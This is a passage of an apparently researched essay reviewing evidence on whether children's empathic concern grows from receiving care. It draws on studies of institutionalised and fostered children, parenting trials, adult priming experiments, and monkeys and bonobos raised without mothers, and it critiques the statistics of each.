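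Researchers measured overfriendliness by asking parents whether the child was too friendly with strangers, intruded on them or seemed unaware of social boundaries. A six-year-old with this problem might take a stranger's hand in a shop and walk off with them. When the adoptees were in their early twenties, the odds of showing more of these signs were about 12 times as high for those with more than six months of deprivation as for the British adoptees. This figure is converted from the researchers' estimate, and its plausible range is about 3 to nearly 60.

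Overfriendly children are interested in people but seem to lack the ordinary preference for familiar people over strangers. We might not have expected that interest if infants learn that people matter only by having someone answer their hunger and cold. It is unclear what this means for their concern for others. Such a child might comfort anyone who cries, or she might approach people mainly to get something from them, and the researchers did not test which.

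Many of the adoptees also formed close relationships later. Among young adults who had spent more than six months in an institution, 68% rated their relationship with their adoptive parents as good, compared with 50% of the British adoptees. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), but these ratings show no sign that early deprivation left them unable to feel close to a parent.

The autism-like features include difficulty with communication and obsessional interests. The researchers originally called them "quasi-autism" because they expected the features to fade more than they did. These features make it harder to judge a child's concern for others. A girl who has trouble reading faces may not notice that a boy is upset, or may stand beside him talking about trains because she does not know what else to do. Her difficulty is with cognitive empathy, but a parent could easily mistake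 it for coldness.

### Are these children more callous?

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues did not measure empathic concern. The project's nearest measure is of callous-unemotional traits. In *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees* (2012), Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter studied these traits when the children were about 15. They sent the teenagers and their parents a questionnaire with 24 statements, each rated from 0 to 3, then compared the highest-scoring fifth of the sample with everyone else.

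The teenagers with the highest scores had not spent significantly longer in an institution than the others. If a lack of care makes children callous, we might expect those who had gone without it for longest to be the most callous. But this result is weak evidence that time does not matter, for three reasons:

- The *p*-value was 0.08, which means that a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if there were no true difference. That is slightly above the usual threshold of 5%.
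- Splitting the sample at the top fifth wastes information, because a teenager just below the line counts the same as the kindest one in the study.
- If most of the harm comes between 6 and 12 months, a child who stayed for 12 months might be no better off than one who stayed for 30. Length of stay would then be a poor guide to callousness even if deprivation caused it.

Kumsta and colleagues conclude that institutional deprivation can lead to callous-unemotional traits, and think it unlikely that genes strongly influenced the traits in this sample. They were mainly interested in whether callous teenagers also behave badly. Parents rated 22 teenagers high on these traits, and 19 of them did not have conduct disorder, a diagnosis for serious and repeated aggression or rule-breaking. Children who are callous because of deprivation may therefore be less hostile than the term suggests. The teenagers'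 adoptive families may also have kept them out of trouble.

Pasalich and colleagues describe a further analysis of the same adoptees at 15, which compared those with and without lasting problems from deprivation, such as overfriendliness or autism-like features. Among those who had spent more than six months in an institution, parents gave higher callous-unemotional scores to teenagers with such a problem than to those without one. The teenagers' ratings of themselves showed no such difference. The parents may have seen a coldness that the teenagers did not recognise, or mistaken awkwardness for coldness.

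### Does time in care make a difference?

Pasalich and colleagues looked for every study that had measured callous-unemotional traits in people who had lived in institutions, residential homes or foster families. They found 22, but several used the same children. Average scores were high in most groups, including the Romanian adoptees. They also report that children who had been in care generally scored higher than children living with their birth families. The same was true of children in a randomised trial of foster care in Bucharest, described in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015).

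The finding of no link between these traits and time spent in care rests on only two studies. One was by Kumsta and colleagues, and the other was a Spanish study of foster children, who scored higher on these traits than other children their age. In one analysis, however, children with longer stays in foster care did not differ significantly from the comparison group.

The number of days in care is a crude measure of what a child has missed, because a year with an affectionate foster mother counts the same as a year on an understaffed ward. Time on the ward may make a child more callous while time with the foster mother makes her less so, and these effects could cancel out if researchers put such children in one sample.

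A larger problem with blaming care itself is that many children enter it after abuse or neglect at home, and some have parents with serious problems of their own. In *Longitudinal Associations Between Parenting and Child Behaviour Problems*, Schütte, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) compared 86 German foster children aged roughly two to seven with 148 children in their birth families. All the foster children had experienced maltreatment or neglect. The foster children's average callous-unemotional score was 1.01 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.79 for the others.

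This gap of about 0.7 standard deviations is large for this field, but the questionnaire's reliability was only 0.58, so individual scores contain a lot of error. Foster parents who had known a child for at most two years may also have mistaken wariness for a lack of feeling.

Some children may also have learned not to show or feel much. Pasalich and colleagues describe a theory of two routes to callous-unemotional traits. Some children are born with weak emotional reactions to other people. Others react strongly but learn to "switch off" their emotions because life at home is too painful. A boy who has done this may look blank when another child cries, although it would have upset him before.

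If the theory is right, such a boy still has the capacity for concern, and his concern might return once he feels safe. Attachment theorists would expect this too. But the theory is hard to test with a questionnaire that records only how cold a child seems.

### What if the children have enough to eat?

Cuadros and colleagues studied a temporary home for children in Cali, Colombia, which is much closer to the ideal test. They judge that it probably belongs at Gunnar's third or fourth level, meaning it met most of the children's needs except family life. They compared 26 children aged four to six from this home with 25 children of similar age, sex and social background who had always lived with their birth families.

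In a fishing game, each child and an experimenter held connected rods and had three minutes to catch as many rubber bath animals as they could. The children from the home caught 3.92 on average and the others 5.60, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.011).

The task measures cooperation, and nobody in it is in distress. A child might catch fewer animals because she is clumsy, unused to such games or uneasy with an unfamiliar adult. So we cannot infer from the result whether she would comfort someone who was crying.

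Caregivers also filled in a questionnaire about how the children handled emotions. Children from the home were more likely to avoid upsetting situations, to soothe themselves and to shout or lash out. Across both groups, children who avoided upsetting situations more often caught fewer animals. This fits the emotion regulation account of concern.

But the caregivers also rated the children from the home as more likely to physically approach someone for help, which is odd if growing up without one steady caregiver teaches children to expect no help. Staff may have rated the children in the home while parents rated the others, so some of these differences may reflect who did the rating.

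Cuadros and colleagues also tested how well the children could sense changes in their own bodies, which matters for the theory that infants learn to recognise their feelings through an adult's care. The children did jumping jacks and then chose a picture, from a slow turtle to a fast jaguar, to show how fast their hearts were beating. The researchers compared these choices with readings from a heart monitor. On average, children from the home underestimated how much their heart rate had changed, while the others overestimated it.

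The average error was smaller for children from the home (−0.23 compared with 0.49), so there is no clear sign that they were worse at reading their own bodies. Cuadros and colleagues still suggest that early stress may have disturbed communication between brain and body.

The researchers also acknowledge that the study was small and had no comparison group of children living in difficult homes. The children in Cali were in legal proceedings to restore their rights. Some had probably been through a great deal before they arrived at the home, and this could explain the difference in cooperation better than living there does.

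Paine, Fahey and colleagues (2020), in *Early adversity predicts adoptees' enduring emotional and behavioral problems in childhood*, followed 96 children in Wales for four years after adoption. Adoptive parents gave slightly higher ratings for prosocial behaviour to children who had spent more days in care before adoption. This might at first seem to contradict the Colombian study.

In the UK, though, "care" before adoption usually means a temporary foster family or relatives. These children had generally left homes with abuse, neglect or other serious trouble, so for many of them, more days in care meant more time with a safer caregiver. Paine and colleagues interpret the result this way. The result therefore gives only weak support to the idea that steady care encourages concern.

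The effect is very small. Each extra day in care went with a prosocial behaviour score 0.001 points higher on a ten-point scale, so a full year would add about 0.4 points. The simple correlation between days in care and prosocial behaviour was 0.02, and the link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other influences, including the child's previous score. Adoptive parents who rate a child as helpful may also be thinking of chores rather than how the child responds to someone who is crying.

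### Is hostile care worse than missing care?

Some children have a caregiver who is regularly there but hurts them. These cases help to show whether a caregiver's presence is enough.

The best-known evidence is Main and George's day-care study, which compared ten abused toddlers with ten others. When another child was upset, the abused toddlers showed anger or fear, but never concern. Both groups came from disadvantaged families, so poverty is less likely to explain the difference.

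With only ten children, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no concern even if a quarter of all abused toddlers sometimes showed it. Toddlers often ignore another child's distress, so a few hours in day care may offer little opportunity to see concern. Bonnie Klimes-Dougan and Janet Kistner reported similar behaviour in another small study in 1990, in which physically abused preschoolers responded to other children's distress with more aggression and withdrawal than children who had not been abused.

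These toddlers responded to crying with anger or fear, which indifferent children do not usually do, so they seem to have found it threatening. A child whose own crying has led to a beating might reasonably feel alarmed when someone else cries. Crying might not seem like a signal to do anything to a child who has been neither hurt nor comforted.

Researchers have since asked adults about their childhoods to see whether abuse and neglect have different effects. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How do childhood abuse and neglect affect prosocial behavior*, surveyed 1,569 Chinese students with an average age of 18. They describe abuse as harmful input and neglect as missing input, and expected neglect to damage empathy more. Benz, Dimitroff and colleagues (2023), in *Increased empathic distress in adults*, surveyed 228 German-speaking adults, some recruited through online trauma forums.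 Both teams measured empathy with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, and the table gives the correlations.

| Childhood experience | Personal distress (Benz) | Personal distress (Chen) | Empathic concern (Benz) | Empathic concern (Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional abuse | 0.43 | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Physical abuse | 0.35 | 0.08 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Sexual abuse | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
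| Emotional neglect | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Physical neglect | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

In both studies, people who remembered more emotional abuse were more easily upset by others' suffering, but reported just as much concern as people who remembered less. This also fits the emotion regulation account, because they may still care but find another person's pain harder to bear.

The two studies differ on neglect. In the Chinese sample, people who remembered more neglect reported slightly less concern, as we would expect if concern depends on having received care. The correlation of −0.11 is very weak and accounts for only about 1% of the differences in concern between people. Benz and colleagues found no such link, but with 228 people they could easily have missed one that small.

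Benz and colleagues also found that neglect was associated with personal distress about as strongly as abuse was. Many people experience both, and the two correlated at 0.42 in the Chinese sample, so their effects are difficult to separate.

Both surveys rely on people's memories, and Benz and colleagues point out that someone who is easily distressed may also remember childhood as worse than it was. Their participants could donate part of their payment to charity, and those high in personal distress gave neither more nor less than others. Benz and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which adults who had experienced childhood trauma reported more empathy than others, but the comparison group was small because only 21% of the sample reported no trauma.

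Adults who report abuse seem to have ordinary levels of concern for others, while the abused toddlers in day care showed none. Perhaps people recover, or the toddlers had suffered worse abuse than most of the adults. An adult might also describe herself as caring on a questionnaire and still freeze or leave when someone cries in front of her.

### How many deprived children develop ordinary concern?

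None of these researchers counted how many deprived children grew up to be as concerned about others as most people are. The closest figure from the English and Romanian Adoptees study is that 15 of the 72 young adults with more than six months of deprivation (21%) had none of the problems the researchers tracked at any age. That standard does not include concern for others, and it is strict enough that a man who was restless at school but is kind to his friends would not meet it.

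The callous-unemotional scores at 15 give a rough idea of how many teenagers met a less strict standard. Pasalich and colleagues use cut-offs of 21 for parents' ratings and 24 for teenagers' own ratings to identify raised traits. Based on the averages Kumsta and colleagues report, about 40% of the teenagers probably scored below the cut-off on their parents' ratings, and about 70% on their own. These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve within each group. They may overstate how well children do after severe deprivation, because some adoptees in the project had spent little or no time in an institution.

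The German foster children's callousness scores also overlapped a good deal with those of other children. If the foster children's scores follow a bell curve, about three in ten of them were less callous than the average child in a birth family. A poor start therefore seems to raise the risk of low concern for others without making it inevitable. This goes against the strongest version of the claim that people care only because someone cared for them. But nearly all these children were later cared for by foster or adoptive parents, and the Romanian children may have had a favourite nurse or an older child who looked after them, so few if any had gone without care altogether.

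The evidence that needs alone produce concern for others is no stronger. On average, children who have spent time in care seem colder to the adults around them, which we would not expect if needs were enough. But most of these children had also suffered hunger, abuse or neglect.

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, interviews or a fishing game. Researchers observed children's responses to another child's real distress only in the studies of abused children in day care, and those children had a caregiver who hurt them rather than no steady caregiver. To test the question directly, researchers would need to stage a knee injury in front of children from a well-run institution and children who had stayed at home with equally troubled families.

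## Does concern grow when care is improved by experiment?

Children who lived in institutions often differed from other children before they arrived, and parents who comfort their children well may also pass on genes that contribute to kindness. An experiment can avoid both problems. If researchers choose at random which children receive better care, the groups should start out alike, and any later difference in concern too large to be chance can be attributed to the care.

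Researchers have run an experiment to improve the care of institutionalised children only once, in Bucharest. Others have coached parents, taught compassion to teenagers or reminded adults of someone who loves them. These experiments are easier to run, but they change a person's life much less than moving a toddler from an institution to a family.

### How did the Bucharest trial work?

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001. Niu, Buzzell and colleagues (2024) describe its design in *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*. Project researchers recruited 136 children under 31 months old from the city's institutions, excluding those about to be adopted and those with serious conditions such as fetal alcohol syndrome. They drew numbers from a hat to assign 68 children to foster care and 68 to "care as usual". The two groups did not differ significantly in age,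 height, weight, head circumference or early development.

Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest at the time, so the team recruited, trained and supervised 56 foster families. According to Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019), in *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the families were meant to provide an adult who was available, read the child's signals, gave her things to do and enjoyed her company. The children were 22 months old on average when the researchers assigned them to groups. A third group of 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, showed how children in the same city normally develop.

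The trial caused a long ethical debate, because half of the children stayed in places that the researchers expected to harm them. As one safeguard, the researchers did not stop children in the care-as-usual group from being adopted, returning to their parents or moving to the government foster homes that gradually opened. Many of these children left. The trial ended when the children were 54 months old, and according to *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*, local authorities then took over the foster network. Some children in the foster group also changed homes later.

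By age 12, the contrast between the groups had therefore blurred. Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues (2018) report in *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* that children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions.

In an intent-to-treat analysis, the researchers still compared the children by the group they were randomly assigned to in 2001, wherever they lived now. This keeps the comparison fair, since the children who find families may be the healthiest or most charming, but it makes the benefit of a family look smaller. Suppose foster care lowers a child's callousness score by six points compared with staying in an institution, and half of the care-as-usual children move to families that help them just as much. The care-as-usual average then drops by three points, and the researchers see a difference of three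 instead of six.

### Were the foster children less callous at 12?

Humphreys and colleagues measured callous-unemotional traits when the children were about 12 years and nine months old. They could include 95 of the original 136, along with 50 children who had never lived in an institution. Those 50 scored significantly lower on these traits than the rest.

The comparison between the two randomised groups is less clear. Pasalich and colleagues reported that the groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but that children in the care-as-usual group were "7.20 times more likely" to score above a cut-off for high trait levels.

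That phrase could refer to risk, the share of children who score high, or to odds, the number who score high divided by the number who don't. The distinction matters a great deal here:

| Foster children with a high score | Care-as-usual children with a high score, if 7.2 compares risks | Care-as-usual children with a high score, if 7.2 compares odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 27% |
| 10% | 72% | 44% |
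| 20% | impossible (144%) | 64% |

The figure of 7.2 is probably an odds ratio, because the usual statistical method for a yes-or-no outcome produces odds ratios. It could be a risk ratio only if fewer than 14% of the foster children had a high score.

The cut-off may show a large difference when the averages don't because foster care prevented extreme coldness but did little for the children in the middle. That would be an important effect, and an average could easily hide it. The difference could also be due to chance, with a few children happening to fall on one side of the cut-off. If, for example, 11 of 47 care-as-usual children and two of 48 foster children scored above it, the odds ratio would be about 7. If two more foster children had each answered one question differently and crossed the cut-off, the ratio would be 3.4. I would trust the cut-off result much more if the averages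 had clearly differed in the same direction.

### Why only the boys?

Humphreys and colleagues found that boys in the foster care group had significantly lower callous-unemotional scores than boys in the care-as-usual group. They did not find this difference among girls.

The boys' result uses the whole scale, so it avoids the problem with the cut-off, but the number of boys is small. The sample that Wade and colleagues drew from the same children at age 12 had 27 boys in the care-as-usual group and 24 in the foster group. Groups of this size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. When a study this small does find a difference, its estimate is therefore likely to be too large.

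Boys might benefit more because they tend to score higher on these traits than girls, which leaves more room for improvement. But a significant result in boys and a non-significant one in girls does not show that the effect differs between them, since the girls' groups were small too. Researchers need to test the difference between the two effects directly, and ideally predict it in advance and replicate it in other children, but no second trial of this kind exists.

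### Did comforting make the difference?

Humphreys and colleagues also found that the caregivers' response to distress, but not their warmth, statistically explained the effect of foster care on the boys' callousness. This matches what Davidov and Grusec found in ordinary families and fits the emotion regulation account.

The draw from the hat gives this result only limited support, because it decided which boys went to foster families but not which foster mothers were good at comforting or which boys let themselves be comforted. A boy who reaches for his foster mother when he is hurt gives her more chances to respond well, and may have been less callous at 12 in any case. It is also hard to separate warmth from comforting in a study of about 50 boys. If the study measured warmth a little less precisely than comforting, warmth would have looked less important for that reason alone.

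In the same trial, Sheridan and colleagues tested how well the children learned patterns by having them press the key that matched each number on a screen. Foster care improved this learning, and teachers reported better peer relationships for children who had learned the patterns well. The mediation analysis therefore showed an indirect path from foster care, through learning, to better peer relationships. Yet the foster children did not have better peer relationships than the care-as-usual children (*p* = 0.93). Some statisticians accept such a path without an overall effect, for example when another influence cancels it out, but the children's peer relationships would still be no better on average.

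An earlier analysis from the project makes it hard to credit secure attachment with the boys' improvement. At 42 months, girls in foster care were much more likely to be securely attached than girls in care as usual, but the difference among boys was small enough to be due to chance. So attachment improved most clearly in girls, while callousness fell most clearly in boys. If security were the main route from care to concern, we would expect both to improve in the same children. The groups were too small to rule out that route, but the pattern adds to the evidence from Stern's thesis and the general-population study of callousness, where attachment did not explain the link with parenting either.

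Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* turns the finding into advice to be sensitive to a child's distress. That is probably good advice, but the trial cannot support it for most parents, because it compared a trained foster family with a ward where a crying toddler might get no response. We can learn little from it about what happens when a reasonably attentive parent becomes more attentive.

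### What did the later follow-ups find?

At 16, the children in the foster group were less irritable than those in the care-as-usual group. Niu and colleagues measured irritability with six questions about anger and loss of temper, scored from 0 to 12 in total. The average was 3.82 in the care-as-usual group, 2.59 in the foster group and 1.29 among children who had never been in an institution, so foster care closed about half of the gap. The difference between the randomised groups was 0.4 standard deviations (range 0.02 to 0.78), and it remained when the researchers allowed for how negative the children's moods had been before the trial.

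The teenagers and their caregivers answered these questions. The caregiver was a parent or foster parent for those in families and the staff member who knew them best for those in group care. As in the Cali study, some of the difference may be due to who did the rating, although averaging in the teenagers' own answers reduces this problem.

Foster care also seems to have protected the teenagers against some effects of stress. Wade and colleagues counted stressful events at age 12, such as a death in the family, and measured aggression and rule-breaking at 16. Each additional event was associated with an increase in these problems of 0.18 standard deviations in the care-as-usual group and 0.02 in the foster group. For events outside the child's control, the figures were 0.32 and 0.05. The plausible ranges for the two groups overlap in both cases, so the size of the protection is uncertain.

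This result fits the idea that good care teaches children to cope with strong feelings, but it does not show whether they care more about other people. A teenager may cope with her grandmother's death without hitting anyone and still walk past a crying classmate. In the English and Romanian study, most of the callous adoptees did not behave badly.

Two broader analyses have the same limitation. *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence*, by Humphreys, Miron and colleagues, combined seven areas of life at age 12, of which only two were relationships with family and peers. Tumolo's *Children With Early Severe Deprivation Benefit From High-Quality Foster Care* describes an analysis of almost 20 years of assessments, in which the foster group had less severe psychological problems and did better cognitively and physically.

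None of these results comes from watching how a child responds to someone in distress. The trial's closest measure is the callousness questionnaire at age 12. The researchers could still measure this response more directly in the participants, who are now in their mid-twenties and some of whom will soon have children.

### Does coaching parents increase their children's concern?

Other trials have tried to improve the care children receive from their own parents. The best-known summary, *Less Is More* (Bakermans-Kranenburg, van IJzendoorn and Juffer, 2003), pooled 70 studies. In the randomised studies, the programmes improved parents' sensitivity by about 0.33 standard deviations and children's attachment security by about 0.20.

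These gains are worth having, but we should not expect them to produce a detectable increase in concern. In the meta-analysis by Xu and colleagues, security correlated at 0.16 with affective empathy. Even if this correlation were entirely causal, which is a generous assumption, a programme that improves security by 0.20 standard deviations would increase affective empathy by only 0.20 × 0.16, or about 0.03 standard deviations. A trial would need around 15,000 families in each group to detect this reliably. Finding no effect on empathy in a trial with 100 families is therefore no evidence against attachment theory, and a large effect in such a trial is probably due to chance or to a change in something other than security.

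Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up is a ten-session programme that focuses on comforting. According to the Communication Initiative, it helps caregivers to comfort a distressed child and to follow the child's lead at other times. It suits foster parents because a toddler who has been let down before may push an adult away when he needs comfort, and the adult has to learn to comfort him anyway. In a 2012 trial with 120 maltreated or at-risk children, Bernard, Dozier and colleagues found that 52% of children whose parents took the programme were securely attached, compared with 33% of those whose parents took a different programme of the same length.

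In a small follow-up study, Lewis-Morrarty, Dozier and colleagues (2012) tested foster children aged four to six on theory of mind, the ability to understand that other people have thoughts and feelings of their own. Children whose foster parents had taken the programme did better than those whose foster parents had taken the alternative, and about as well as children who had never been in foster care. This is good evidence for an effect on cognitive empathy, if the sample was not too small to trust, but no evidence for an effect on concern.

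Video feedback focuses more on what parents notice. A visitor films the parent and child at home, then watches the film with the parent and points out moments when the child asked for something and the parent responded. O'Farrelly and colleagues (2021) tested one such programme in England with 300 families whose toddlers already had difficult behaviour. Five months later, the children in the programme had fewer behaviour problems, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The main outcome was problems such as tantrums and defiance, so the trial provides little evidence about whether calmer toddlers are also more caring.

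### Can treatment make callous children kinder?

Some programmes are for children who already seem to lack concern. Standard parent-child interaction therapy, in which a therapist coaches a parent through an earpiece while the parent plays with the child, often works less well for these children, so a team in Sydney adapted it. The therapists coached parents to be more affectionate, for example by sitting closer during play and "putting the 'smile' into their voice" when they praised the child (Medical Xpress, 2022). The adapted therapy also relies more on rewards than on punishment and teaches the children emotional skills directly.

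*Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2022) compared the adapted therapy with the standard one in 43 families with a child aged three to seven. According to Education Today's *New Therapy for Kids with Treatment-Resistant Behavioural Problems has Lasting Results* (2022), improvements in disruptive and prosocial behaviour were more likely to last after the adapted therapy.

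This is encouraging for parents who have been told that such a child can't change, but it is limited evidence about where concern comes from. The trial was small, with about 21 families in each group. The adapted therapy also changed affection, discipline and the teaching of emotional skills at the same time, so we can't tell which of the three helped. And a child who shares more because his parents now reward sharing may not have become more concerned about others.

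A far larger American programme, Fast Track, gives some idea of how much the affection matters. Pasalich, Witkiewitz and McMahon (2015), in *Indirect Effects of the Fast Track Intervention on Conduct Disorder Symptoms*, analysed 891 children whose behaviour in kindergarten put them at high risk. Half received ten years of help, including parent training and lessons in social skills. Observers rated the parents' warmth in the first two years of school, and parents rated their children's callous-unemotional traits in the seventh year. The programme made parents warmer, and children with warmer parents were less callous later. It also reduced harsh discipline, and that reduction predicted fewer symptoms of conduct disorder rather than less callousness.

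In the Bucharest study, comforting explained the effect on callousness and warmth did not, while in Fast Track warmth explained it. These results may not conflict. The Fast Track analysis had no separate measure of how parents responded to distress, so the warmth ratings may have partly captured that response. The children were also at different ages. A toddler who has never had a reliable adult may need comfort most, while a six-year-old who is always in trouble may need to feel that his mother likes him. Both results come from mediation analyses, which I have given reasons to doubt.

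### Can concern be taught without changing the care?

If concern is mostly a skill, teaching it might be quicker than changing who looks after a child. Reddy, Negi and colleagues (2013) tried this in *Cognitive-Based Compassion Training*, with about 70 American teenagers in foster care. Half took a six-week course of meditation and reflection on their feelings towards others, and the rest waited. At the end, the groups did not differ on the researchers' measures, and the course had not reduced callous-unemotional traits. Pasalich and colleagues list the trial among the few that tested a way of reducing these traits in children in care.

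Teenagers who practised more became more hopeful, but feeling hopeful may have led them to practise more. Many said that the course had helped them, and some described responding more kindly to other people. Six weeks is short compared with years of moving between homes, and with 35 teenagers in each group the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. The null result is therefore weak evidence that compassion cannot be taught.

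Training can also increase empathy without changing what children do. Thiede, Stengelin and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Causal Effects of Empathy on Children's Prosociality in Politeness Dilemmas*, gave some of 96 German children aged five to eight an exercise that increased their empathy. The children then rated drawings and could spare an artist's feelings with a polite lie or cheer the artist up. The trained children did this no more than the others, although children's empathy before the training was linked to their prosocial behaviour. This result should make us careful about the correlations between empathy and kindness in earlier studies. But whether to lie about a bad drawing is also a question of honesty, and an empathic child might reasonably decide against it.

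Neither study compared teaching with care. To find out whether children learn concern mainly by instruction or by being looked after, researchers would have to give one group a course and the other a better caregiver, then watch how both groups respond to someone in distress.

### Does holding a newborn change the adult brain?

Premature babies often spend their first weeks in an incubator, with much less touch than other newborns. In the late 1990s, Ruth Feldman and her colleagues in Israel began following premature babies whose mothers held them against their bare chests for about an hour a day over two weeks. Ulmer Yaniv, Salomon and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of members of this group as young adults and reported the results in *Synchronous caregiving from birth to adulthood tunes humans' social brain*.

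Mothers and children who had this early contact were more in tune with each other at every age from infancy to adulthood. In people who had experienced more of this synchrony, the amygdala and insula distinguished more sharply between other people's emotions. These regions help people register what matters and how their own body feels. The result fits Atzil and colleagues' account of how infants become interested in people.

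The researchers in this study did not assign babies to groups at random, however. They matched the babies who were held with babies who had ordinary incubator care and were similar in characteristics such as birth weight and medical condition. The two groups of mothers may still have differed in ways no one recorded. The link between being held and the adult brain also runs through synchrony, which the researchers observed but did not manipulate, and which a child's temperament and genes can affect. Brain activity that distinguishes sadness from joy more clearly is also closer to cognitive empathy than to concern.

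A trial in Bogotá randomly assigned premature babies to skin-to-skin care. Charpak, Tessier and colleagues (2017) followed up 264 of them about 20 years later and found that those who had been held were less aggressive and less hyperactive, and that their parents had been more protective and nurturing. This is much stronger evidence that early contact has lasting effects than a study without random assignment could give. But the babies who were held also went home earlier and their parents received more support, and the study measured aggression rather than concern.

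### What happens when adults are reminded of someone who loves them?

Attachment researchers can't randomly assign people a secure childhood, but they can briefly make them feel secure. Mikulincer, Shaver, Gillath and Nitzberg (2005) used this method, called security priming, in *Attachment, Caregiving, and Altruism*. In one experiment, students in Israel and the United States watched a young woman, apparently on a live video link, do a series of increasingly unpleasant tasks. She became more and more upset as she looked at gory photographs and then had to touch a rat. Meanwhile, a computer flashed a name too briefly for the students to read. Some were shown the name of a person they turned to for comfort, and others the name of someone else they knew.

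Students exposed to the name of a comforting person reported more compassion for the woman and were more willing to take her place. Consciously thinking about the comforting person had a similar effect. As in the couples experiments, more avoidant students felt less compassion and were less willing to help, while more anxious students felt more personal distress but did not help more.

Further experiments in the same paper tested whether people helped only to feel better. Participants who were not reminded of security cared more about a stranger in need when they expected some reward, such as sharing her relief, while those who were reminded cared about as much either way. This supports Gillath and colleagues' argument that security relieves a worry that interferes with concern.

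Psychologists have failed to repeat many famous priming effects since 2005, and effects of words that people cannot consciously see are among the most doubtful. Gillath, Karantzas and colleagues pooled about 120 studies in *Attachment Security Priming: A Meta-Analysis* (2022) and found a positive effect on average. But the studies measured outcomes ranging from mood to views of one's partner, and only a small share measured compassion. Unpublished null results could also make the average too high. A large replication of the original helping experiment, with its design and analysis fixed in advance, would be more convincing than another pooled average.

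Even if the effect is real, the reminder only made the students readier, for a few minutes, to act on a concern for others that they probably already had. They also already had someone whose name could comfort them, and the effect does not show that this person gave them their concern in the first place. To test that with a reminder, researchers would need participants who have no such name to flash.

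## What do animals raised without mothers show?

Researchers have raised monkeys without their mothers, which would be unethical with children, and have moved rat pups between litters. They can randomly assign who raises a young animal and give animals with different upbringings the same food, warmth and space, so differences in bodily needs cannot explain why some help others more.

*Long-Term Alterations of Glucocorticoid Receptor Expression and CD4+ T Cells* (2025) describes an experiment with rhesus monkeys that shows how closely upbringing can be controlled. The researchers randomly assigned newborns to competent foster mothers or to abusive ones, who dragged, threw or stepped on their infants. They later compared 12 adolescents raised by abusive mothers with 11 raised by competent ones, but they measured stress-hormone receptors and immune cells, not how the monkeys treated a companion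 in distress. Studies of helping and comforting have either had less control over upbringing or varied the animals' company rather than their mothering.

### What became of Harlow's monkeys?

In the 1950s many researchers thought that an infant needs its mother only for food. *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* recounts how the American psychologist Harry Harlow tested this with rhesus monkeys. He took infants from their mothers the day after birth and raised each one alone with two dummies. One was wire mesh and provided food, and the other was covered in terry cloth and provided none. The infants spent far more time with the cloth dummy. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) concluded that their bond with it was essentially the same as a bond with a real mother.

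A cloth dummy gives an infant something to cling to but never responds, and Harlow and his colleagues also raised monkeys with even less. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* describes two conditions: infants in total isolation could not see, hear, smell or touch another monkey, while those in partial isolation could see, hear and smell other monkeys but not touch them. Ethical rules would most likely forbid the most extreme of these experiments today.

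Some of the isolated females later had infants. *Physical contact in parent-infant relationship* reports that these "motherless mothers" ignored or abused their first infants. The infants kept trying to cling to them for months, until the mothers allowed it and became less brutal. The mothers treated their later infants better.

Females raised without mothers had ordinary needs and had known plenty of distress, yet at first they did not care for their own infants. This is awkward for the view that concern for others comes mostly from evolution. Preston traces human concern to the care that mammals give their young, so a mother's care for her own infant should be the response that depends least on experience.

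However, isolation took away all company, not only a mother. Later researchers raised females without mothers but with constant access to monkeys their own age, and these females had fewer problems as mothers. Some capacity for care also seems to have survived isolation, since a persistent infant could bring it out years later. We cannot tell from a monkey's mothering whether she would comfort an unrelated monkey who was hurt.

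### Which bonobos comfort others?

Bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees and humans, often hug, touch or mount a companion who has just lost a fight. Lola ya Bonobo, a sanctuary near Kinshasa in the Democratic Republic of Congo, rescues orphans from the illegal trade in meat and pets. Some have since had young, so orphans and mother-reared bonobos live in the same groups.

Clay and de Waal (2013), in *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, recorded 356 fights among 36 of the sanctuary's bonobos. Bonobos often touch each other anyway, so the researchers compared the minutes after each fight with a matched period without one. A bystander made friendly contact with the victim sooner after the fight in an average of 53.5% of comparisons, and sooner in the matched period in 20.2%. Consoled victims scratched themselves, a sign of anxiety, about half as often as in the matched periods.

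Bystanders were most likely to console a victim if they were within five metres and the victim was a relative or close companion. Juveniles consoled more than adults, so consolation probably does not require adult intelligence. Mother-reared bonobos consoled more than orphans. Only 12.5% of their consoling contacts were with their mothers, so they were not simply running to their mothers for safety. But only six of the bystanders were mother-reared, and all six were juveniles, so a few unusually friendly individuals could account for much of the difference.

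In a second paper, *Development of socio-emotional competence in bonobos* (2013), Clay and de Waal found that juveniles who recovered faster from a lost fight or another upset were more likely to console others. Orphans kept scratching for longer after a fight or tantrum and were more likely to start screaming again, according to Live Science's *Young Apes Develop Empathy Like Human Kids*. According to *For primates, having a mother helps them learn social skills* (2021), an article on the campaign site Palm Oil Detectives, mother-reared juveniles tended to go straight to a distressed companion within three metres, while orphans tended to flee, move away or scream.

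This fits the emotion regulation account, which de Waal also used to explain the orphans' behaviour in The Christian Science Monitor's *Need a hug?*. But the orphans may simply have consoled others less because they had only a third as many friends as mother-reared juveniles, and bonobos mostly console their friends.

### Did the orphans suffer from more than the loss of a mother?

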